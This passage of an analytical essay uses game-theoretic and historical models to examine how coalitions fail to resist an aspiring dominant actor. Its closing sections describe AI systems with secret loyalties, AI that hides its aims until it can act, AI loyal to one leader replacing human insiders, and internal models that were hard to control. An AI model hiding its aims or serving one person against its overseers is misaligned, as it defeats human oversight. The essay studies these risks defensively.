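Chwe argues that models like Granovetter's overstate the fragility of resistance because communication in them runs only one way, from people who act earlier to people who act later. In a group of 30 people with thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on up to 15, 15, again counting themselves, the two with thresholds of 1 start and everyone else follows. If both of their thresholds rise to 2, the one-way model predicts that nobody will act. But four people now each need just one companion, so if any two of them talk to each other, both can act and the rest can follow.

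The same applies to the six-member coalition in which the leader stopped a cascade by raising B's threshold from 4 percent of total capability to 5. If B and C agree to move together, B can count on the 12 percent held by A and C, and C can count on the 10 percent held by A and B. Both amounts are enough, so the cascade resumes. A leader who relies on small concessions to break the sequence must therefore also keep neighboring members from talking frankly to each other.

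Even so, a large coalition doesn't need common knowledge among all its members. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, finds that the smallest networks sufficient for coordination divide people into stages, from initial adopters to late adopters. People in each stage need to know about the earlier stages and have common knowledge among themselves. Someone who can see that enough others have already acted doesn't need to know what they know about her.

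Watching what others do is enough when the early moves are visible and the people who make them can hold out until others join. A government that restricts trade with an aspiring dominant actor may be able to wait months for its allies to follow. Soldiers ordered to fire must decide at almost the same time, and a lone refuser may be arrested before anyone else hears of the refusal. Common knowledge, or common p-belief at a high level, matters most when, as with the soldiers, each person must take a serious risk before seeing what the others do.

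This requirement also affects who takes part. In *Common Knowledge on Networks*, Liddell and DeDeo (2015) simulated networks of 100 people under different decision rules. When people copied neighbors who had recently acted, nearly everyone participated at about the same rate. When they acted only as part of a large enough clique of willing people, some participated often and others hardly ever, and those in tightly connected neighborhoods did best. Under a third rule, called "egoist", people assume that everyone they talk to knows what they know. In the square, an egoist Ann would protest. She would be safe if the other three were egoists too, but alone if they reasoned carefully.

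### How people behave in experiments

Many people seem to fall between the careful reasoner and the egoist. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) varied how participants learned the payoffs from working with a partner. In the private condition, each partner received the information separately. In the shared condition, a messenger brought it to both, and in the common condition, both heard it over a loudspeaker. The four experiments involved a total of 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

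In one scenario, making hot dogs with a butcher paid off only if the butcher also chose to do so. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10 percent of participants tried to coordinate when they had private knowledge, just under half when they had either of two kinds of shared knowledge, and about 90 percent when they had common knowledge.

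The large gap between shared and common knowledge supports the theory, since the rewards were the same in both cases. But under the theory of the two generals, almost nobody should act on shared knowledge if the risk is high enough, and nearly half did. Those participants may have reasoned less carefully than the theory assumes, or been more willing to gamble in a game about hot dogs than they would be if failure meant prison.

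In a real emergency, people may also be unsure whether there is a threat at all. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Male students at Columbia University filled out a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came through a wall vent. Eighteen of the 24 students who were alone reported the smoke within six minutes, compared with one of the ten who each sat with two accomplices told to ignore it.

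Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each participant had been as likely to report the smoke as people who sat alone, someone would have reported it in 98 percent of groups. Someone did in only three of the eight. Those who stayed in their seats later explained the smoke as steam, air-conditioning vapor or a "truth gas". Each had apparently kept a calm face while checking the others for alarm, and had taken their calm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

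Everyone in the experiment could see the smoke and could see that the others were in the same room. They had common knowledge that there was smoke, but not that it was dangerous. An aspiring dominant actor's new data center or military exercise may likewise be public without anyone being sure how others interpret it. Each student could also have reported the smoke alone, without any threat of punishment. They still held back, perhaps because they did not want to look foolish.

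### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, built on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. People still leave when it rings because it creates common knowledge that there may be a fire, and they can then go without the embarrassment they would risk by walking out alone at the first smell of smoke.

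Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI will provide no equivalent signal. He expects experts to keep disagreeing and each new result to be open to a reassuring interpretation. He notes that even people close to a breakthrough can think it is far off. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they achieved it. Yudkowsky argues that if everyone waits until alarm about AI looks respectable, that moment may never come or may come too late. Open letters can be seen as deliberate attempts to create such a moment.

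In *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), AI risk researcher Katja Grace disputes the comparison. She argues that fire alarms don't work mainly by relieving people of embarrassment, and that groups can overcome this kind of paralysis in other ways. An alarm might work even without common knowledge. A person alone in a building has nobody to be embarrassed in front of, but may still leave because the alarm suggests a fire, the rules require it or the noise is unbearable. If Grace is right, evidence about AI could persuade people gradually, without a single event that makes concern acceptable to everyone at once.

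Her reply is most persuasive where people can act individually, for example by changing their research or speaking to a colleague. It is less useful to a company or state that fears retaliation. Unlike a person in a burning building, who can leave alone, a member of a coalition may be certain that the threat is real and still need others to act with it.

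## Can a rising actor deter resistance by seeming stronger than it is?

A coalition member who is sure of the threat, and fairly sure that others will resist, still has to judge how many resisters are needed to succeed. That number depends on the aspiring dominant actor's strength, which the actor usually knows better than its opponents do. If the actor can seem stronger than it is, it may deter an attack that would have succeeded.

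Economists study this problem with global games, models of coordination in which each player has a slightly different private estimate of the facts. Carlsson and van Damme introduced them in 1993, and Morris and Shin used them in 1998 to explain currency attacks. Other researchers have since applied them to bank runs and revolutions, and Boix and Svolik have used them to study power-sharing between a dictator and his allies.

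### How weak must a regime be to fall?

*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) describes a regime of strength θ, which falls if the share of citizens attacking it is at least θ. A regime of strength 0.4 falls if 40 percent attack. In a coalition, the aspiring dominant actor takes the place of the regime, and the members take the place of the citizens. A citizen who attacks gives up c and gains 1 if the regime falls, while one who stays out gets nothing either way. She should therefore attack if she thinks the regime's chance of falling is greater than c. This is the stag hunt formula L/(G + L) again, with G = 1 − c for a successful attack and L = c for a failed one.

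If θ were common knowledge, the model would often allow two outcomes. A regime with θ below 0 collapses by itself, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everyone attacks. In between, a regime falls if everyone expects an attack and survives if nobody does.

Now suppose each citizen sees only a private signal x, which equals the regime's strength θ plus random noise e that differs from person to person. Before seeing it, she considers every strength equally likely. Each citizen attacks if her signal is below a cutoff x\*, and the regime falls if θ is below a critical value θ\*.

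A citizen whose signal is exactly x\* is undecided, so she must put the regime's chance of falling at c. From where she stands, the regime falls if her noise e was greater than x\* − θ\*, so the probability of noise that large is c. A regime of strength θ\* faces attack from everyone whose noise is below x\* − θ\*, and their share must be 1 − c. At the critical strength this share is just enough to bring the regime down, so

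θ\* = 1 − c

If attacking costs 0.6, only regimes weaker than 0.4 fall. A regime of strength 0.5 survives, even though half the citizens could bring it down and all of them may know roughly how strong it is. Raising the cost of attacking to 0.8 would let a regime of strength 0.21 survive too.

The answer doesn't depend on the amount of noise, so even a tiny amount leaves only one outcome. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) outlines a proof that starts with the citizens who have the most extreme signals and works inward. Suppose signals are never off by more than 0.05, with every error in that range equally likely, and attacking costs 0.6. A citizen whose signal is above 1.05 knows that the regime can't fall, so she stays out. Even if everyone else attacks, a citizen needs at least a 60 percent chance that the regime's strength, θ, is below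 1, so she also stays out if her signal is above 0.99. Everyone can work this out and expect no attack from people with signals above 0.99. A regime must then be weaker than about 0.945 to fall, so everyone with a signal above 0.935 stays out too, and repeating this reasoning lowers the cutoff further. A similar chain starts with citizens who are sure the regime is collapsing and works upward. The two chains meet at a signal of 0.39. With that cutoff, everyone attacks a regime of strength 0.34, 40 percent attack one of strength 0.40, and nobody attacks one of strength 0.44.

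Getting from 0.99 to within 0.01 of the cutoff takes 43 rounds of this reasoning, and few people would think that far. More plausibly, people settle into the cutoff as a habit, because nobody gains by departing from it once the others follow it.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova add a share of committed opponents, a, who attack whatever their signals. The critical strength becomes

θ\* = a + (1 − a)(1 − c)

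With c at 0.6 and 10 percent of citizens committed to attacking, the critical strength rises from 0.40 to 0.46. The increase is only six points because four in ten of the committed citizens would have attacked a regime at the critical point anyway. But they also embolden everyone else. With the same noise as before, a regime of strength 0.43 would be attacked by 10 percent of citizens if nobody were committed, and by 73 percent, including the committed, if 10 percent were. This effect depends on the other citizens knowing how many are committed, as they do in this model. If the committed citizens hide, they add only their own numbers to the attack.

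### When everyone sees the same evidence

Suppose that trusted inspectors announce that θ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The regime is then certain to fall if everyone attacks and certain to survive if nobody does, so both outcomes are equilibria again, whatever the citizens' private signals. The chains of reasoning in the private case started with people who would attack, or stay out, regardless of what the others did. After the announcement, everyone knows that there are no such people, so the chains can't start.

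Public evidence can help one side even if it only sets an upper or lower limit on the regime's strength, θ. Public proof that θ is below 0.8 makes a successful attack possible against a regime of strength 0.7, which would have been safe if citizens had only private signals. Public proof that θ is above 0.2 makes it possible for a regime of strength 0.3 to survive. A coalition therefore benefits most from shared evidence that the aspiring dominant actor can be beaten, while the actor benefits from shared evidence that it won't collapse on its own.

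Public news can have this effect without ruling anything out, if it is precise enough compared with what people know privately. It also has more effect than the same news given privately, as with the loudspeaker in the hot-dog experiment. According to *Transparency Protest and Autocratic Instability*, this is why public economic data can make mass protest feasible under an autocracy.

A regime's visible actions can be public signals. Lukyanov considers a ruler who knows θ and can pay to make attacking more dangerous, for instance by putting more police on the streets. Only a ruler who expects to survive would pay for this, so the police presence shows everyone that θ is above some minimum. If citizens expect each other to stay home when they see it, they all do. Many levels of force could work as this cue, so the model has a range of equilibria, as does a similar 2006 model by George-Marios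 Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan. Lukyanov warns that people may instead read a crackdown as a "signal of fear" and attack more aggressively. That is plausible, but it doesn't happen in the equilibria he constructs, where nobody attacks after the crackdown and a weak ruler loses only the money spent on it.

Citizens may also hold back because they expect a public warning. In *Panics and Early Warnings* (2025), agents choose both whether and when to attack. If they can rely on a prompt warning before a disaster, their only reasonable strategy is to wait for it and follow it, which prevents panicked attacks on a sound regime. A coalition that relied on such a warning would also wait for it, so an aspiring dominant actor that could suppress the warning could delay or prevent resistance.

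### Propaganda that people believe

In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's full model, the regime can spend resources to raise every citizen's signal of its strength by an amount y, and an opposition leader can spend resources to lower it by z. Citizens don't adjust for this manipulation. Suppose the noise in the signals follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the cost of attacking is 0.6, so that citizens attack if their signals are below about 0.375. If the regime's strength is 0.35, 60 percent of citizens would attack and it would fall. If it raises signals by 0.1 and the opposition leader does nothing, only 23 percent attack and it survives.

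Neither side spends anything if θ is below 0 or above 1, because the outcome is already certain. Both spend more when private signals are precise, since citizens then respond more strongly to what they see. When Lukyanov and Makhmudova solve the model for an attack cost of one half, the regime at its tipping point produces exactly as much propaganda as the opposition, and the two cancel out. Yet the paper's abstract and the journal version, *Public communication in regime change games* (2026), both report that a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda. The solution does not support treating a ruler's silence as a sign of imminent collapse.

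All this assumes that citizens are naive. A citizen who knew y and z could correct her signal and ignore both campaigns. Lukyanov and Makhmudova defend the assumption by citing polarization and overload, but they also give an example of people who did not take propaganda at face value. In Belarus in 2020, an official result of more than 80 percent for Alexander Lukashenko was so implausible that it brought crowds into the streets.

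### Propaganda that people know about

Edmond's 2011 working paper, *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, shows why rational citizens may be unable to correct for a regime's exaggeration of its strength. If every regime exaggerated by 0.1, citizens would subtract 0.1 and the propaganda would have no effect. In the model, citizens know that the regime pressures the media and exactly what it stands to gain. But how much it exaggerates depends on its true strength, which only the regime knows, so citizens don't know how much to subtract.

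Exaggeration can greatly reduce resistance. If the bell curve of noise and the attack cost of 0.6 stay the same, and exaggerating by 0.1 hurts the regime as much as having another 10 percent of citizens attack it, then by Edmond's equations the critical strength falls from 0.40 to about 0.25. Every regime between 0.25 and 0.45 exaggerates just enough to look like one of strength 0.45. The weakest of them would have been attacked by 63 percent of citizens if it had been honest, but is attacked by only 5 percent when it exaggerates. A citizen whose signal is 0.45 can't tell whether to subtract nothing, 0.1 or 0.2 to correct for exaggeration.

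Citizens also have to act separately. When their signals are precise, most signals are close to the average, and a small exaggeration pushes nearly all of them past the cutoff. In the limit of perfect precision, every regime with strength θ above 0 survives. If citizens could pool their signals and act as one, and stronger regimes always looked at least slightly stronger, they could infer the regime's true strength from the average signal and would bring down every regime with θ below 1. Coalition members therefore have reason to compare evidence and decide together, because better evidence alone may make each of them easier to deter.

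*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (Li, Song and Zhao, 2022) finds that a regime that can design its citizens' information does best by telling some of them the truth and others that it is slightly stronger than it really is. Purely public messages work less well.

### Does more information help the regime or its opponents?

Edmond separates the quantity of information from its reliability. Quantity is the total precision of a citizen's signals (one divided by the variance of the noise), which grows with the number of media outlets. Reliability is the weight that outlets give to the truth over the regime's preferred message. Each unit of exaggeration costs the regime 1 if outlets give the truth no weight and 2 if they give it half the weight, because the regime must then push twice as hard for the same effect. The table applies his equations to an attack cost of 0.6.

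| Total precision | Cost per unit of exaggeration | Critical strength |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Exaggeration impossible | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.30 |

More precise information helps the regime, because more citizens are close to the cutoff it needs to move them past, but more reliable information hurts it by raising the cost of exaggeration. Doubling that cost offsets a fourfold increase in precision, so doubling both makes the regime easier to overthrow.

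Edmond uses this to contrast two information revolutions. Nazi Germany subsidized radios while controlling what they broadcast, so people received more information but it was less reliable, and both changes helped the regime. Social media also increased the amount of information, but its sources were harder to control. The Egyptian government seems to have feared social media more than it hoped to use it, since Google's services were inaccessible in Egypt for five days from January 28, 2011, at the height of the protests.

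The two-to-one ratio is of limited use for prediction. Edmond derives it for costs that rise linearly and measures reliability by the regime's cost of exaggerating, which outsiders can rarely observe. On this measure, reliability doubles when the weight on truth rises from 90 to 95 percent, just as it does when the weight rises from zero to 50 percent.

According to the abstract of Edmond's published article of the same title (2013), a regime is still harder to overthrow if the number of signals is fixed and each is precise enough. Adding more signals raises the regime's costs along with total precision, which makes the regime easier to overthrow unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information. The abstract doesn't mention the earlier ratio, but that ratio gives an idea of how strong those economies must be. Four times as many outlets give four times the precision, so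 the regime gains only if swaying them all costs less than twice as much as before. A government that can censor every outlet through one office might meet that condition, as might one that used AI to write its propaganda.

### When exaggeration fails

Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, also assume fully rational citizens, and find that exaggeration saves no regime if citizens risk little enough by attacking. Such citizens will attack even when their signals suggest that the regime will probably survive. To deter them, a regime at the critical strength would have to exaggerate so much that staying in power would not be worth the effort. Stronger regimes, which would have survived anyway, exaggerate to reduce unrest, but citizens correctly allow for this, so the same regimes fall as would have fallen without exaggeration. When attacking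 is very risky, so few people attack regimes near the critical strength that none of these regimes exaggerates.

Kyriazis and Lou's conditions imply that exaggeration is useless if attacking costs less than about 0.07, assuming that exaggeration has a cost of 1 and that the noise in people's signals follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Exaggeration saves some regimes if attacking costs between 0.07 and 0.75, and doesn't occur above that. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the lower limit is practically zero and the upper one is about 0.95. Kyriazis and Lou agree with Edmond that exaggeration becomes fully effective as signals become perfectly precise. The case where exaggeration is useless therefore matters most when people are poorly informed and have little to fear, which is unlikely to be true of people opposing an actor that can jail or ruin them.

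Edmond's working paper, which uses the same straight-line costs, has no such exception. It reports that exaggeration helps whenever any regime uses it, provided the cost of attacking is below one half. The difference appears to arise because, in Edmond's solution, every surviving regime below a certain strength exaggerates, including some for which exaggerating would not be worth its cost.

The working paper's own equations contradict its further claim that manipulation can backfire when signals are imprecise, making the regime easier to overthrow than if it could not exaggerate. Let q be the share of citizens who would attack a regime of critical strength θ\* if it were honest. Because exaggeration is optional, it can't leave the regime worse off against a given cutoff, so θ\* is at most q. The undecided citizen's condition gives θ\* = (1 − q)(1 − c)/c. Together these imply that θ\* cannot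 exceed 1 − c, the critical strength without propaganda. This fits Kyriazis and Lou, who find that exaggeration may help the regime, have no effect or not occur, but never harms it. In slides from April 2025, they also state that exaggeration always helps the regime if the first small exaggeration costs almost nothing, though their July slides list this only as a conjecture.

Propaganda can therefore be useless against rational citizens who know the regime's incentives, but in these models it can't backfire. The Belarusian protests need another explanation. Perhaps people who found the official election result absurd could assume that their neighbors did too, because the result was public.

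### Does anyone have to believe it?

*Propaganda and credulity* (Little 2017) models citizens who decide how strongly to support a government and want both to reward good performance and to match what others do. A few believe inflated reports of the government's performance. The rest know the reports are false, but they expect the believers to support the government more because of them, so they increase their own support too.

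If a tenth of citizens are fully credulous and everyone puts 90 percent of the weight on matching others, the informed citizens behave as if they believed 47 percent of the exaggeration. With 99 percent of the weight on matching, the figure is 91 percent. The informed can't lead the credulous toward the truth, because the credulous don't know what the informed know. A dominant actor's boasts could deter a coalition of skeptics if each skeptic thought that some of the others believed them. Open discussion might show the skeptics that fewer had been fooled than they feared.

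Making false claims easier to check has a less certain effect. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), easier fact-checking leads the regime to make vaguer public statements, since bold ones invite scrutiny. As monitoring improves further, the regime turns from persuasion to falsification and eventually to repression. People may therefore learn less about the regime's strength even if they catch more lies.

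Propaganda may also deter people simply by being everywhere. Henderson's *The True Purpose of Propaganda* describes a survey in which Haifeng Huang asked Chinese citizens how familiar they were with their government's messages. Those who knew the messages better were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to call it strong and less willing to express dissent. The survey can't establish that the messages caused this, since people who already feared the state may have paid closer attention to its messages.

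## How could a rise to dominance stay unnoticed until it is too late?

The regimes in these models gain by looking stronger than they are. But an aspiring dominant actor may do better to avoid attention while its opponents can still stop it. It can grow in steps that seem too small to fight over, or that its opponents can't see clearly, until they can no longer stop it.

### Salami tactics

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades back and forth, going a little deeper each time and arguing that nothing has really changed. Before long his parents are shouting at him to stay where they can see him.

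The usual name for this is salami tactics. Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, slice by slice. An aspiring dominant actor can break up the coalition against it, as Rákosi did, and also weaken a rule gradually, as Schelling's child does.

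The stag hunt helps explain why a single slice is hard to resist. In the first example, joint success was worth 4 and a member who acted alone lost 2, so a member needed to be one-third confident that the other would act. Suppose the actor takes the same prize in ten steps, each worth 0.4. A member who resists alone still loses 2, so a member who considers one step by itself needs to be 2/2.4, or 83 percent, confident that the other will act. Both members may sensibly stay out each time, and after ten steps they have lost the whole prize, which they would have fought for if the actor had tried to take it all at once.

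A member who recognizes the pattern, and believes that stopping the first step would stop the rest, weighs what she could lose by acting against the whole 4 and needs only one-third confidence. But her partner may see an isolated incident and need 83 percent, so she can't count on him. Waiting for better evidence also raises the confidence needed if nobody can undo the steps already taken. After five steps, only 2 is left to save, and even a member who sees the whole plan needs to be 50 percent confident. After eight steps, she needs 71 percent.

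Maass models a state's decision to expand through a series of grabs. This approach is more attractive when retaliation would be very damaging, the victims are unlikely to reverse a grab, each grab is easy, and the state can calm fears that it will take more. Calming those fears makes the victims less likely to see the grabs as parts of a larger expansion.

Ambiguity helps the intruder as well. Schelling notes that no country is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. An intruder can therefore send a convoy or an aircraft across the line, call it a mistake if anyone objects, and treat it as a precedent if nobody does. Slow pressure also helps. A landlord who wants a tenant out is less likely to provoke violence by turning off the water and electricity than by dragging the family into the street. The victims of an expanding power can use slow pressure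 too. In June 1945, French troops refused to leave the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, and President Truman got them out by halting American supplies to the French army.

Salami tactics can fail. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realizing that American patience had a limit. He suggests that a defender who sometimes overreacts, unpredictably, leaves fewer safe loopholes. If each of ten steps has a 10 percent chance of provoking a full response, the chance that at least one will do so is 65 percent. This is harder for a coalition to achieve. If two members must respond together, and each independently reacts to one step in ten, both will react to the same step only one time in a hundred, and the chance of a joint response over ten steps is below 10 percent. They would do better to agree in advance on a line and to punish anyone who crosses it together.

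Rákosi's version works best on people who look only one move ahead. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which any group can expel the others if it has more power than they do. Suppose A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5, and D has 10. If A and B help D to expel C, D is then stronger than the two of them together and can expel them next. If A and B foresee this, they can join C and use their combined power of 12 to remove D first. Acemoglu and colleagues compare D to Lavrentiy Beria, whom the rest of the Soviet leadership eliminated after Stalin's death. But everyone in the model knows how powerful the others are. If D's power had grown to 13 before the other three noticed the danger, they would have been too weak to remove D even together.

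### When allies can no longer remove a ruler

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik work out when a dictator's allies can no longer replace him. The dictator holds a share λ of the country's power and needs a share κ to govern, so he must recruit allies who hold κ − λ. If κ is 0.50, a ruler with 0.30 needs allies who hold 0.20. Once he has 0.45, he needs only 0.05, and above 0.50 he needs none.

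To replace him, his opponents must also assemble κ, and they must do it without him. People outside his circle hold 1 − κ, so the remaining 2κ − 1 has to come from his allies. As a share of those allies, this is

(2κ − 1)/(κ − λ)

When κ is exactly 0.50, the outsiders already hold half the power and need no defectors. The threat from the allies is easier to follow when κ is 0.60 and allies worth 0.20 must defect.

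| Ruler's share of power (λ) | Allies he needs (κ − λ) | Share of them who must defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% |

Once he holds more than 0.40, everyone else together holds less than the 0.60 needed to govern, so no coalition can replace him. Until he reaches 0.60 himself, he still recruits allies and shares the spoils with them, and may look much like the partner he was before. His allies could still leave the country without a working government by refusing to serve him, but if they raise the alarm only when he stops needing them, it is too late to govern in his place.

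The allies' threat weakens well before that point. Each ally privately estimates what she would gain under a challenger. She rebels if her estimate exceeds the share who must defect multiplied by r + b, where r is the penalty for a failed rebellion and b is what the ruler gives her. Suppose the ruler has broken his promise and gives her nothing, and the penalty is 1. When he holds 0.10 of the power, she rebels if her estimate exceeds 0.40, but when he holds 0.35, it must exceed 0.80. The ruler can therefore get away with a betrayal that would earlier have led his allies to remove him.

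Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models a ruler who uses his position to take power from his allies, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. Everyone knows how much power the ruler has, but he can hide how much there is to share. When his allies receive little, they can't tell whether there was little to share or he took more than agreed. As Gehlbach and colleagues summarize the model, he can succeed because his allies have imperfect information about his actions and neither side can make binding promises. A coup is dangerous, so allies who aren't sure that he has broken the bargain have reason to hesitate. Each grab they let pass weakens their next threat, until they can no longer credibly threaten him.

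In his later book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik emphasizes a different uncertainty. The allies hesitate because they don't know whether a rebellion would succeed. He calls a ruler a contested autocrat while his allies can still threaten him, and an established autocrat once they no longer can. He expects few contested autocrats to become established. For example, if a ruler needs six successful power grabs and has a 25 percent chance of being overthrown at each, he has only about an 18 percent chance of completing all six. Once he has completed three, his chance of completing the rest is 42 percent, even if his allies are just as vigilant as before.

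Until the purges of 1936 to 1938, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's main decision-making body, was a collective leadership that generally followed its own rules. Boix and Svolik report that those rules stayed essentially the same after Stalin had established his dominance, but he now chose who attended, what they discussed and where they met, often late at night and without records. Anyone who looked only at the rules would have missed the change. After Stalin's death, the leadership began meeting according to the rules again, and in 1957 several members noticed that Nikita Khrushchev was increasingly acting alone. They feared that he would eliminate them and tried to unseat him, but failed.

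Secrecy can be only part of the explanation, because the members of a ruler's inner circle usually notice when he removes one of them. They may hold back out of fear, or because each hopes someone else will take the risk of opposing him.

A ruler can also cheat one ally at a time. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of a model by Roger Myerson. Suppose a ruler with two allies must survive two challenges. He survives each challenge if both allies help, has a 70 percent chance if only one helps, and falls if neither does. Helping costs an ally 3 each time. If the ruler survives both challenges, he gains 5 and each ally gains 4. To make their help worthwhile, he must pay each ally 2 after the first challenge.

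Paying both allies leaves the leader with 1. If he secretly pays only one, the cheated ally leaves but the other stays, and the leader can expect 0.7 × 5 − 2, or 1.5. The paid ally would leave too if he knew what had happened, because he would expect only 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, for an effort that costs him 3. A council in which both allies can see the payments therefore deters the leader from cheating. But if the leader had an 80 percent chance of surviving with one ally, that ally would expect 3.2 and stay even after learning of the betrayal, so openness protects the allies only while the leader needs both.

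### Steps that honest leaders also take

Elected leaders who want to escape control can often use reforms that also have an innocent purpose. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government whose reform may enable later violations of the rule of law. After the reform, citizens must decide whether to replace the government, without knowing what it ultimately intends.

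Suppose one government in five is secretly planning abuses, and keeping a dishonest government harms citizens three times as much as replacing an honest one. Citizens should then replace any government they think is more than 25 percent likely to be dishonest. If every government would want a particular reform, citizens learn nothing from seeing it, so they still put the risk at 20 percent and keep the government. If every dishonest government but only half of honest ones would want it, citizens should raise their estimate to one third and replace the government. A would-be autocrat is therefore safest with a reform that honest governments also want.

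Citizens who start with slightly different suspicions can also reach opposite conclusions from the same reform. Someone who began at 20 percent would keep the government, while someone who began at 30 percent would replace it. In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) find that defenders of democracy often disagree about what is happening and how urgent it is. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, draw on sixteen cases of backsliding, the gradual weakening of democracy by elected rulers, and argue that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

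People may also see exactly what a leader is doing and accept it. Luo and Przeworski (2019), in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, use a model to explain why people who stand to lose from democratic backsliding don't react in time. Citizens may find a leader so appealing that they knowingly let him weaken democracy. Or they may be so polarized that many oppose him whoever the challenger is, and he can stay in office only by backsliding. Neither case depends on deception, so better information would do little. Similarly, coalition members who fail to resist an aspiring dominant actor may already know what it is doing, and some may expect to do well under it.

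*Why Democracies Survive* reports that from 1920 to 2019, democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agrees with Andrew Little and Anne Meng that recent leaders have not entrenched themselves more effectively than earlier ones. This evidence weakens the claim that small steps usually lead to domination. It also gives coalition members a defensible reason to ignore the first warnings, which will often be false alarms.

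But some of those democracies may have survived because people resisted early. ZME Science's *This is how autocrats quietly take over* describes research by political scientists including Rachel Riedl and Kenneth Roberts. They credit early, vocal opposition with stopping some autocrats and cite partial recoveries in countries such as Poland and Brazil. Voters in a backsliding democracy may also get another chance to remove its leaders at the next election, while outsiders have no regular vote on the leaders of an AI company.

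### AI and the loss of insiders

Insiders are the people most likely to remove a dictator. Svolik counts 303 dictators who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and for whom the cause is clear. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. These figures leave out rulers who were never overthrown, so they don't show how often insiders succeed, but they suggest that a ruler who no longer needed human insiders would be free of the main danger to his position.

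Advanced AI could help a rise to dominance stay unnoticed by doing the work of people who might refuse orders or warn others. Forethought argues that leaders could use AI systems loyal to one person to replace even the supporters who helped them gain power, and that a secret weapons program might not need human researchers, who could expose it.

In Boix and Svolik's terms, automation can raise λ, the leader's share of power, without a confrontation. Suppose replacing the leader takes 0.60 of the power (κ). He holds 0.35, and officers, officials and engineers hold 0.10 through the work they do. If AI that obeys only the leader takes over that work, his share rises to 0.45 and everyone else's falls from 0.65 to 0.55, which is too little to replace him. He has arrested nobody and may have broken no law, and the AI purchase may appear in the budget as a saving.

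Some of this would happen in public. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president introduces AI throughout the executive branch and tells it to put the president's instructions first. The press objects and officials resign, but the judiciary allows the plan to go ahead. Such resignations normally alert the public and leave the government short of staff. Here they would still alert the public, but AI could do the work of those who left.

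AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the law or the public while favoring one person's interests. Researchers have already built demonstration systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially if they have replaced their own employees, and expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect when a project is far ahead of its overseers. Coalition members might then underestimate λ, even if they carefully watched the people around the aspiring dominant actor, because systems they counted as neutral, or even as their own, would side with him.

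Exclusive access to the most capable systems is a further danger, because outsiders tend to judge an AI company by what it sells, and its internal models may be much better. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

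OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests. It had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

The article does not suggest that either company is seeking domination. The employees want to withhold the models because they fear what the models could do. But a company that wanted sole use of a powerful model would also withhold it, and could give the same reason. The stronger the safety case for keeping a model private, the less outsiders can infer about the company's intentions from its decision, just as citizens learn little about a government from a reform that every government would like. An internal model can also give its owner a large advantage that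 nobody planned.

### What gives a rise away

Large AI projects are hard to hide completely. They need chips, electricity and skilled people, so suppliers, power companies and former employees may notice them, and outside analysts can look for the same signs. These signs are better evidence of a project's size than of its achievements. A data center's power supply roughly indicates how much computing it can do, but not how capable its models are or who controls them. A better training method might make the models much more capable without a new building.

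An unreleased model's results can reveal more. The power of the unreleased models was already public when Mills's article appeared. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mills also links unreleased models to security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An actor trying to hide its progress could withhold proofs, but it might find it harder to conceal an incident at another company.

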